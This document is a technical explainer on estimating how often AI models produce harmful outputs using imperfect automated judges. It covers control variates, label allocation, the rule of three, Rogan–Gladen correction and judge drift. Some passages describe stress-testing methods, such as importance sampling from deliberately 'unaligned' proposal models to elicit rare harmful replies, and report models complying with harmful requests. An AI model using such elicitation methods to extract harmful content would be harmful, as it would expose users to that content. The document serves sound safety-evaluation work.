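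The value of ρ² used for planning also has to come from outputs like those in the new study. If an evaluator used 0.74, from the sample with extra unsafe responses, when the true value on ordinary outputs was 0.51, they would collect only about half the labels needed. The estimate could still be unbiased, but its standard error would be nearly 40% larger than planned.

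## What happens when harmful outputs are rare?

Suppose a developer retrains the model and the true harmful-output rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, while the judge keeps its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are now harmful. The judge flags 80 of these, but it also flags 4,995 harmless ones, so only 1.6% of its flags are correct. As a result, ρ² falls from 0.335 to 0.012, and correcting the estimate with the judge's scores saves about six labels out of 500.

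The judge recognises harm as well as before, but its false flags now add far more variation to the scores than its correct flags do. When θ is much smaller than the false-flag rate, ρ² is roughly proportional to θ. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, describe the same effect in tests of whether a measurement is related to a rare outcome. They simulated 100 cases and between 100 and 1,900 non-cases, keeping the average difference between the two groups the same. Adding non-cases lowered the correlation, and the chance of detecting the relationship levelled off well below 100%.

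A judge with fewer false flags is still useful. The table keeps sensitivity at 80%.

| Specificity | False flags per 100,000 outputs (θ = 0.1%) | ρ² at θ = 5% | ρ² at θ = 1% | ρ² at θ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4,995 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 99% | 999 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.058 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Raising the sensitivity to 100% instead, with specificity still at 95%, would increase ρ² only from 0.012 to 0.019. The false-flag rate therefore has to be well below θ for the judge to help correct an estimate of rare harm.

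In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest reach a similar conclusion about uncorrected rates. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-flag rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They therefore tune their judge's instructions to minimise false flags while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

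Experts can check a very low false-flag rate by reading every flagged output. If 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful and a judge with 99.99% specificity catches 80 of them, it flags only about 90 outputs in total. The 20 harmful outputs it misses are much harder to find, because they are scattered among the about 99,910 that it passed.

### When the experts find nothing harmful

When θ = 0.1%, a random sample of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no harmful ones. Every label is then zero, so the labels' covariance with the judge's scores and the estimated coefficient are also zero. The estimate and its standard error are both zero, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. Post-stratification gives the same result, because the measured harm rate is zero in both groups. If the coefficient is fixed in advance, the standard error is above zero, but it reflects only the variation in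 the judge's flags.

A clean sample does at least put a ceiling on the rate. If the true rate is θ, the chance of finding no harm in n labels is (1 − θ)ⁿ, or about e^(−nθ). This falls below 5% when nθ exceeds 3.0, so the 95% upper limit is

θ ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 clean labels, the limit is 0.6%, six times the true rate in the example. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a collection meet a given criterion, uses 2.303/n, the limit for 90% confidence. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), medical researchers have recommended upper limits of this kind since the 1980s, including for surgical complications that have not yet occurred.

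AI evaluations often report such zeros. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.11%.

Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 labeled outputs with none found harmful, or 250 hours of reading at five minutes each. Even a model with a true rate of 0.02% would fail this test 45% of the time, because the sample would contain at least one harmful output.

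When the sample contains a few harmful outputs, the usual interval is still unreliable. With one harmful output in 500, it runs from −0.2% to 0.6%. The exact binomial interval, which uses the true distribution of the count instead of a normal approximation, runs from 0.005% to 1.1%.

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) offers intervals that use a judge's scores and stay valid in small samples. An e-value for a proposed rate is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 if that rate is correct. The e-value for the correct rate therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, so the rates with e-values below 20 form a valid 95% interval. In the paper's estimate of diabetes prevalence, this method gave narrower intervals than either labels alone or ordinary prediction-powered inference. However, diabetes is far more common than 0.1%, and labels that are all zero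 give any method little information.

### Using the judge to choose what to label

When harmful outputs are rare, the judge is more useful for choosing which outputs to label than for adjusting the estimate afterwards. At θ = 0.1%, a flagged output has a 1.6% chance of being harmful and a passed output has a 0.02% chance, so an evaluator can find more harmful outputs by sending experts a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the passed ones. The estimate still weights each group's harm rate by the group's size, as in post-stratification, but the evaluator decides how many labels each group receives.

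Neyman's rule gives the best split. If a group makes up a share W of the pool and has harm rate r, its number of labels should be proportional to W√(r(1 − r)). This equals the square root of Wr × W(1 − r), the harmful and harmless parts of the group as shares of the whole pool. Let s be the judge's sensitivity and f its false-flag rate. The two quantities are then

- flagged: √(θ(1 − θ)) × √(sf)
- passed: √(θ(1 − θ)) × √((1 − s)(1 − f))

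At the best split, the variance is the square of their sum, divided by n. Dividing by the variance for randomly chosen labels, θ(1 − θ)/n, leaves

[√(sf) + √((1 − s)(1 − f))]²

The harmful-output rate θ cancels out of the formula. For the running judge, the formula gives (0.200 + 0.436)² = 0.404, so putting 31% of the labels on flagged outputs cuts the variance by 60%, whether θ is 5% or 0.1%. With 500 labels and θ = 0.1%, the standard error falls from 0.14 to 0.09 percentage points. Without this allocation, reaching 0.09 would take about 1,240 labels. The chance of finding no harmful outputs with 500 labels also falls, from 61% to 8%.

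The next table compares this use of the judge with correcting a random sample, again at θ = 0.1%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Variance removed by correction | Variance removed by best split | Share of labels on flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 1.2% | 60% | 31% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.7% | 81% | 50% |
| 80% | 99% | 5.8% | 71% | 17% |
| 80% | 99.99% | 71% | 79% | 2% |

Missed harm matters much more when the judge is used to choose what to label than when it is used for the correction. Even if the judge raises no false flags, the variance can't fall below the share of harm it misses, which is 20% in three of these rows. A developer may therefore prefer a judge that flags more outputs when choosing what to label.

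The split need not be exact. It beats random labelling whenever the share of labels given to flagged outputs is between f and s, which is 5% to 80% for the judge in the running example. Above 80%, so few labels are left for passed outputs that the estimate is noisier than it would be if the judge were ignored.

### Why the passed outputs still need labels

Flagged outputs are over-represented in the labelled sample, so each label needs a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection. With 500 labels from a pool of 20,000 outputs, each of the 155 labels on flagged outputs represents 6.5 outputs, and each of the 345 labels on passed outputs represents 55. Averaging the labels without these weights would give a rate of about 0.5%, which is five times too high.

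An evaluator who labelled only flagged outputs would estimate 0.08% however many they labelled, because the judge passes a fifth of the harmful outputs. If a new model produced a kind of harm that the judge never flags, the measured rate would not change.

Because the passed group contains so few harmful outputs, most studies of this design underestimate the rate, even though the estimator is unbiased. In 93% of studies, the 345 labeled outputs from that group include no harmful ones, and the estimate averages 0.08%. In the other 7%, each harmful output among the 345 adds 0.28 percentage points to the estimate.

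Upper limits have the same weakness. Suppose experts find two harmful outputs among the 155 flagged ones and none among the 345 passed. The estimate is 0.07%. The evaluator can get a valid 95% upper limit by calculating an exact 97.5% limit for each group, weighting the two by group size and adding them. This gives 1.2%, of which 1.0 percentage points come from the passed group. Concentrating labels on flagged outputs improves the estimate but does little to help an evaluator guarantee that the rate is low.

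### Choosing the split without knowing the harm rates

Several recent methods learn the best split of labels among groups during the study. *TS-Neyman* (2026) draws plausible values for each group's variability and revises them as labels arrive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) forms groups from the judge's stated confidence and can use the judge's scores to estimate each group's variability.

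*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) labels ten outputs in each group before allocating the rest of the labels. It adds a small constant to the counts so that no group has an estimated variance of zero. This would not work well when harm is rare. Ten outputs flagged by the running judge include no harmful ones 85% of the time, and ten passed outputs almost always include none. Both groups then get the same estimated harm rate, 4.5%, so the remaining labels are divided in proportion to group size, which is close to labelling at random. Rough values of s and f from an earlier study are a better guide, because the best split depends only on s and f.

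Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach on benchmark accuracy in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. A smaller model answered each question ten times, and they grouped the questions by how much its answers differed in meaning. They proved that the estimate is unbiased however the labels are divided among the groups, as long as each group gets at least one. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than when questions were chosen for labelling at random, and the method saved 22.9% of labels on average.

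Their rule cautiously adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, although the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.5. For the running judge at θ = 0.1%, the rule would put under 6% of labels on flagged outputs and cut the variance by only about 10%.

They also tried giving each question its own chance of selection, which did worse than random labelling. When the small model was confident about a question that was hard for the tested model, that question was unlikely to be selected and received a very large weight if it was.

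Pinterest does give each item its own selection probability. Dobi and colleagues make this probability proportional to the item's views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant. The constant is a safeguard that gives even the safest-looking item some chance of selection. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and 10,000 labels, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates labels on the riskiest items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. Making the score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but left the estimate unbiased.

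A language model supplies most of Pinterest's labels, so the weights remove the bias from selection but not the bias from that model's mistakes.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

When only one reply in 100,000 is harmful, even a large pool may contain none. With access to token probabilities, an evaluator can draw replies from a related model, called the proposal, that produces harm more often. Each reply x then counts with weight

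w(x) = (probability of x under the tested model) / (probability of x under the proposal)

and the estimate is the average of w(x)Y. This is importance sampling. For a fixed prompt it is unbiased, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the tested model can.

However, a proposal that makes harm more common overall can still give a less precise estimate than ordinary sampling if it makes one form of harm rarer. Suppose harmful replies take two forms, A and B, with probabilities of 0.08% and 0.02% under the tested model. The proposal produces A 40% of the time but B only 0.002% of the time, so the weights are 0.002 for A and 10 for B. In 99% of studies with 500 samples, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.08%, below the true rate of 0.10%. In the other 1%, B usually appears once and adds 2 percentage points to the estimate. The standard error is 0.20 percentage points,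 compared with 0.14 for ordinary sampling, even though the proposal produces harm 400 times as often.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates these two influences. If the proposal produces harm with probability r, the variance from N samples is

(θ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where D measures how far the proposal's mix of harmful replies differs from the tested model's. In the example, 1/r is only 2.5 but D is about 800. The evaluator cannot check D reliably, because the replies that make it large are the ones missing from the sample.

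*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applied importance sampling to 313 harmful requests and five open models. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of requests when it gave its single most likely reply, but 74% of requests received at least one harmful reply among 10,000 drawn by ordinary sampling. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

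An automated judge decided which replies in these tests were harmful. At this scale, wrongly flagging one harmless reply in 10,000 would by itself make 63% of requests appear to have received a harmful reply. Olmo's figure suggests that the false-flag rate on its replies was no higher than about 1 in 50,000, but other models' replies may be harder to judge.

The paper also found that ordinary rewording could change a request's harm probability by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise estimate for one prompt therefore poorly predicts the rate across a population of prompts, so the evaluator still has to sample from that population.

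### The cost of training a proposal

Iterative Unalignment trains a proposal for each event. It tested the method on two small models and more than 300 events that a program can check exactly, such as whether a particular word appears. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling, even counting training. The table gives results for five events in which three words had to appear in order. The accuracy target was loose, requiring only that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true probability.

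| Event probability | Ordinary samples | Weighted samples | Gain without training cost | Gain with training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 12 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 113 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020 | 7.6 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |

If 0.1% of outputs were harmful, training a proposal would probably use far more computing than it saved. Training could still be worthwhile if experts labelled the final sample, because their time would cost much more than the computing. But training also involves checking thousands of replies for harm, which would require an automated judge.

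### Extrapolating from a trend

Reichherzer and colleagues use a series of models indexed by a number α. The fine-tuned model is at −1, the model before fine-tuning is at 0, and higher values fail more often. They measure the failure rate P at a point α\* where failures are common, then follow the trend in its logarithm back to a target β:

log P(β) ≈ log P(α\*) + (β − α\*) × slope

They proved that the slope at α\* equals how fast a reply's log-probability changes with α, averaged over failing replies, so a single labelled batch provides both the rate and the slope. In their main example, 124 of 1,024 replies failed at α = 4.5. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away, so an error of 0.2 in the slope would make the estimate wrong by a factor of three.

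Extrapolating along a straight line assumes that the trend holds, and if it bends, more labels don't remove the error. Importance sampling doesn't need that assumption, so Reichherzer and colleagues applied it to the same batches as a check. They tested both methods on 41 failure rates for versions of Qwen3-8B that wrote code with security flaws, and 37 of the extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. In one task, where the batch contained none of the target model's forms of failure, extrapolation gave 1.3 times the measured rate, while importance sampling gave about 1% of it. In another, where the batch covered 90% of the failures, extrapolation gave five times the measured rate and importance sampling gave 1.3 times.

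These tests covered only short code, fixed prompts and rates that direct sampling could confirm with at least five failures. Finding α\* also took many unlabelled replies. For the short tasks, the experiments used 50,200 replies, of which 14,300 were labelled.

### Adding a control variate

If outputs are already grouped by the judge's verdict and the estimate weights those groups, using the same verdict as a control variate doesn't reduce the variance further. A second judge could serve as a control variate within each group, but if it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, it would remove only about 5% of the remaining variance. It would help much more in choosing which outputs to label. With four groups formed from both verdicts, the best allocation of labels would cut the variance by 84% instead of 60%.

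The weights in importance sampling can serve as a control variate because their mean under the proposal is exactly 1. Next-token controls still have mean zero if the evaluator computes them from the proposal's probabilities. Re and colleagues' readability experiment combined such controls with oversampling of unusual texts.

Adding a judge is riskier. Suppose the proposal produces harm 40% of the time, the true rate is 0.1%, and weights differ only between harmful and harmless replies. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0025 and each harmless one 1.67, so if the control is the weighted flag, one false flag counts as much as 666 correct ones. The evaluator can avoid this by leaving flags on replies with large weights out of the control and estimating the control's mean from a large scored sample from the proposal.

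The score that Reichherzer and colleagues average to find the slope is a sum of next-token controls, with mean zero over all replies at α\*. Using it as a control variate could make the measured rate at α\* more precise. But with 124 failures, the standard error of that rate is already only about 8% of its value, and a control variate can't correct for a trend that curves between α\* and the target.

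## When does the estimate become biased, and do other corrections do better?

An inaccurate judge does not bias the corrected estimate, but a careless procedure can. The proof that the judge's errors cancel relies on four conditions:

- The experts label a random sample of the scored pool.
- The labels and the judge's mean score describe the same population of outputs.
- The same version of the judge produces the scores in both averages, F̄ and p.
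- The evaluator fixes the number of labels in advance, or at least doesn't let the results influence it.

The coefficient β should also come from other data, although estimating it from the same labels causes little bias when there are several hundred.

### A judge mean from last month's model

As with any control variate, an error in the judge's mean passes into the estimate, multiplied by β:

bias = β × (wrong mean − true mean)

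Suppose last month's model had a harmful-output rate of 10%, and the judge flagged 12.5% of its outputs. The new model's rate is 5% and the judge flags 8.75%, but the evaluator saves money by reusing the old 12.5% as the judge's mean. The bias is the coefficient, 0.446, times the 3.75-point gap in flag rates, or 1.7 percentage points, so the estimate averages 6.7%. With 500 labels, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate less than half the time. With 2,000 labels, that falls to about 1%, because the interval is narrower but still centered around 6.7% on average.

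### Labels that are not a random sample

Now suppose that user complaints influence which outputs reach the experts, and a harmful output is twice as likely to be labelled as a harmless one. Harmful outputs then make up 9.5% of the labelled sample, and the judge flags 12.1% of it. The correction lowers the estimate only to 8.0%, which removes a third of the bias. That fraction equals the judge's ρ², because the judge can correct for this kind of selection only to the extent that it predicts harm.

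The bias is easier to correct when the choice of which outputs to label depends only on the judge's verdict. Weighting then removes it completely, as with the deliberately unequal labelling in the previous section, but only if some of the outputs the judge passed are labelled too.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people label 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. A sample like this measures the judge's precision but not how much harm the judge missed. Schwinn and colleagues correct reported rates by multiplying them by precision, which in the running example would give 8.75% × 0.457 = 4.0%. This is one percentage point below the true rate because the judge passes a fifth of harmful outputs.

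### A judge that changes

Many judges are commercial models that the provider can update without notice. If the evaluator scores the pool in January and runs the judge again on the labelled outputs in February, an update in between biases the estimate, just as rewording the judge's instructions would.

The evaluator can prevent this by reusing the January scores for the labelled outputs, which were part of the pool. Even an update halfway through the January run would not bias the estimate, because a random sample of the pool has, on average, the same mix of old and new scores.

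In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured the effects of two real changes to a judge that rated the quality of replies and summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average ratings, by up to 0.07. Stricter instructions lowered one average rating by 0.23. If a harm judge's flag rate shifted by seven percentage points between the two averages, the bias in the running example would be 3.1 percentage points.

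When a product's scores fall, either the product or the judge may have changed. Li separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled outputs that the current judge repeatedly re-scores. Because these outputs stay the same, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change of judge model in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other.

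A judge's verdicts can also vary without any update. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined an open-source safety-evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program did not set the judge's temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied, and verdicts on some borderline items disagreed in up to about half of 20 identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero helped, but the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs. Some newer models don't let users set the temperature.

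Verdicts on ordinary outputs are probably more stable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature one.

Random flips in the judge's verdicts lower ρ² but do not bias the estimate, as long as every output gets its verdict in the same way. The estimate becomes biased if the evaluator treats the two samples differently, for example by rechecking flags in the labelled sample but not in the pool. If a tenth of those flags disappear on the second run, the estimate rises by 0.4 points.

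### The same judge on different outputs

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with humans when the cases it receives change. An anchor set would miss this drift because the outputs in it stay the same.

Judges' error rates seem to depend heavily on what they are judging. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), four safety judges missed between 2% and 50% of harmful outputs on the same test set and wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of harmless ones. Changing only the style of the outputs raised a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

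Schwinn and colleagues tested four specialised safety judges on a balanced sample of outputs from four open models. Average accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. It also varied with the source of the text. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Averaging several judges did not solve the problem, and on some topics the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

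These figures probably understate how well the judges would do on ordinary outputs. Every harmless output in the sample was one that the judge selecting it had wrongly flagged as harmful, and the sample contained no easy refusals. A second judge that caught 90% of the harmful outputs but repeated 80% of those false flags would score 55%, however well it recognised refusals. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that error rates measured on one model's outputs apply to another's.

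A control-variate estimate that uses labels from a fresh random sample remains unbiased under all these shifts. If the judge is no better than chance on the new outputs, ρ² is close to zero and the evaluator saves no labels.

### Stopping when the result looks right

An extreme example shows why the number of labels matters. Suppose an evaluator labels outputs until the first harmful one appears, then reports one divided by the number labelled. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate will average 15.8%, because finding a harmful output early produces a very high estimate that the low estimates from long searches cannot offset.

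Milder versions are easy to justify at the time. Suppose the evaluator checks the corrected estimate after 250 labels, stops if it is below 5%, and otherwise buys 250 more. The evaluator then keeps low estimates unchanged but averages high ones with new data, which lowers the final estimate by about 0.22 percentage points on average.

Repeated significance tests are much less reliable. Li applied an ordinary 5% test after every new observation to streams in which the judge never changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams on one dataset and 67% on the other. A method based on e-values, which remain valid however often the evaluator checks the data, raised one in 3%.

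### Errors that leave the formula looking correct

Taking several replies to each prompt leaves the estimate unbiased, but the usual formula can then understate its standard error. If the 20,000 outputs are ten replies to each of 2,000 prompts, and every prompt either always or never produces a harmful reply, the true standard error is 0.92 points, while the formula gives 0.80.

Real models are between that extreme and full independence. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of prompts got a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. The rest got the same decision in all 20 runs, so 19 of the 20 replies added no information about refusal. The evaluator should therefore compute the standard error from prompts rather than replies. Repeated verdicts on one output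 should likewise count once, and Fiedler (2026) averages them first in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Counting five verdicts as five outputs makes the pool look five times larger than it is and makes the tuned coefficient too high.

Errors in the reference labels are more serious, because no judge can reveal them. If experts mislabel 5% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, the estimate settles at 9.5% when the true rate is 5%. An error rate this high is plausible, since Schwinn and colleagues considered their labels reliable after a review of 90 labels found 95% agreement. When a judge catches harm that the experts missed, the calculation counts it as a false positive.

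Experts should also label without seeing the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which tends to make people agree with it. In a harm evaluation, this would introduce some of the judge's bias into the labels and make the judge look more accurate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct its flag rate directly. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It takes the earlier formula for p and solves it for θ:

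θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, this gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 = 5%. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

If the error rates are known exactly, the evaluator needs no new labels. With 20,000 scores, the standard error is 0.27 points, a third of the control-variate method's standard error with 500 labels.

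However, small errors in the assumed specificity matter a great deal. If it is really 94% and the evaluator uses 95%, the estimate averages 6.3%. Sensitivity matters much less when harm is rare: if it is really 70% instead of 80%, the estimate averages 4.3%. Fiedler gives the general formula, with each difference being the true value minus the assumed one and J computed from the assumed values:

bias = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

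At θ = 5%, one point of specificity therefore matters as much as 19 points of sensitivity.

The corrected rate can be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the method to a film dataset, estimating specificity from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. More labels do not prevent negative rates when harm is very rare. At θ = 0.1%, with specificity estimated from 500 labels, nearly half of the corrected rates for the judge in the running example would be negative.

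### Which assumption is safer?

Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan–Gladen correction because human labels are expensive, so evaluators often reuse old ones as new outputs arrive. This correction is the one that still works if the harmful-output rate has changed but the judge's error rates have not.

The next table uses the earlier example of the evaluator with last month's model. This time the labels come from the old model, which has a 10% harmful-output rate. The judge's mean of 8.75% comes from the new model, whose true rate is 5%.

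| Method | What must stay the same | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels alone | Harmful-output rate | 10.0% |
| Post-stratification | Harm rates among flagged and among passed outputs | 7.7% |
| Difference estimator (β = 1) | Judge's average error | 6.25% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 5.0% |

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail if the length or style of a reply affects the judge, and suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long replies.

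But if the new model's style confuses the judge and specificity falls to 90% on its replies, the judge flags 13.5% of them and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 11.3%. The evaluator would conclude that the new model is slightly worse than the old one, when its rate of harmful output is actually half as high. Labeling a fresh random sample of the new model's replies would give an unbiased estimate in either case.

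Selection also affects the two methods differently. Oversampling harmful outputs biases the control-variate estimate, as in the complaints example, but leaves measured sensitivity and specificity correct if selection is otherwise random. Labelling only flagged outputs has a worse effect on Rogan–Gladen, because measured sensitivity is then 100% and specificity 0%, so J is zero and the formula is undefined.

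### Efficiency with fresh labels

With a binary judge and many random labels from the current population, post-stratification and well-tuned PPI++ are equally precise. Chen and colleagues showed that maximum likelihood matches them. It finds the θ, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels and scores most probable. Prediction-powered inference with β = 1 has a higher variance, and Rogan–Gladen's is higher still unless the judge is perfect.

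The order follows from the coefficients. When sensitivity and specificity are estimated from the same labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate equals the control-variate formula with a coefficient of 1/J. For a binary judge that is better than guessing, the best coefficient is at most 1 and 1/J is at least 1, so Rogan–Gladen overcorrects at least as much as fixing β at 1. In the running example, 1/J is 1.33 and the best coefficient is 0.446.

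| Method, with 500 random labels | Coefficient | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned control variate | 0.446 | 0.80 |
| Labels alone | 0 | 0.97 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 1.06 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 1.37 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate has 1/ρ² times the variance of the tuned estimate, so it has lower variance than labels alone only when ρ² is above one half. Lee and colleagues derived an equivalent condition and tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark they consider easier to judge.

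Chen and colleagues also used Arena data, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They had between 414 and 494 human verdicts per pair and treated a random 10% as labelled. Across 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths, on a scale where a win rate runs from 0 to 1:

| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| PPI++, post-stratification and maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 |
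| Prediction-powered inference (β = 1) | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were too wide to exclude much. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error. Even the best methods gained little from these judges, since the usual formula gives a width of about 0.24–0.26 for 41 to 49 labels alone. The test therefore shows which correction harms the estimate least when the judge is weak, but it doesn't show that any correction reduced the number of labels needed.

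### One set of labels for several models

Rogan–Gladen has a much stronger case when an evaluator wants to compare many models with one judge. If two models share the same error rates, specificity cancels from the difference between them:

θ_B − θ_A = (p_B − p_A) / J

If J is known well, 20,000 scores per model give a standard error of about 0.4 points for the difference between rates of 5% and 6%. Separate control-variate estimates with 500 new labels per model would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. But if the judge's specificity is one point lower on model B's replies, the shared method overstates B's rate by about 1.3 points, which is more than the one-point difference between the models.

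Fiedler tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. With labels from Qwen's answers used for both models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind). With separate labels for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval also did not contain the true difference. These results all come from one random split of the questions, and an unbiased method can be far off on a single split.

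Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing labels. A clear difference rules out sharing, but failing to detect one does not show that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared method still estimated that Gemma was 9 points behind the other model, when the two were almost exactly level.

Checking the assumption properly takes many labels. Measuring the running judge's specificity with a standard error of half a point requires about 1,900 harmless outputs. By labelling 2,000 random outputs, experts could estimate θ itself that precisely without a judge. Sharing error rates across models therefore saves labels only if the evaluator can check a few models and has good reason to expect the same rates on the others, for example because they are closely related versions of one model.

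### Accepting some bias for less variance

Shen and colleagues, in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, argue that an evaluator with few labels should accept a small bias if the reduction in variance more than compensates for it. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, fits θ and the judge's two error rates together but keeps the error rates within plausible limits. The limits prevent a few unusual labels from producing absurdly high or low estimates of those rates.

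Their formulas imply that if the evaluator in the running example knew both error rates exactly, 500 labels and 20,000 other scored outputs would give a standard error of 0.26 points instead of 0.80. But if the assumed false-flag rate is wrong, the estimate is biased, and adding labels doesn't remove the bias as long as the pool stays much larger than the labeled sample. With 50 labels, assuming a rate works better than estimating it if the assumed value is within about 2 points of the truth, a margin that shrinks to about 0.6 points with 500 labels. If the assumed value is off by one point, estimating the rate becomes the better choice at about 200 labels.

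In practice, Shen and colleagues set the limits from the same small labelled sample, using a range with a 75% probability of containing each error rate. This adds no outside knowledge, so the gains are modest. On two datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe language model replies, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best unconstrained methods, about the same improvement as adding roughly 10% more labels. A version that also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. The theory applies to fixed assumed values, not to limits estimated from the same labels, so the evidence for the practical version comes from these experiments.

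### Choosing a correction

For a single model with fresh random labels, a tuned control variate or post-stratification is the best choice. Neither method requires assumptions about the judge's error rates, and Rogan–Gladen would only add variance.

Constrained maximum likelihood is worth considering with about 50 labels, especially if earlier studies of similar outputs provide good limits on the false-flag rate. It suits decisions that need one accurate number, such as which of several training runs to continue. It is less suitable for showing that a model meets a safety threshold, because an estimate biased towards zero could let an unsafe model pass.

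When new labels are impossible, the right method depends on what has changed. If harm has become more or less common but the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes, Rogan–Gladen is appropriate. If the mix of prompts has changed, the evaluator can reweight the old labels. Suppose half the old prompts were about chemistry, with a harm rate of 8%, and half were about coding, with a rate of 2%. If chemistry is now a tenth of the traffic, the reweighted rate is 2.6% instead of 5%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that this reweighting works only if any given case has the same chance of each label as before and the old sample covers every kind of case that now occurs. A new model usually breaks the first condition, since its chance of giving a harmful reply to the same prompt is what the evaluator wants to measure.
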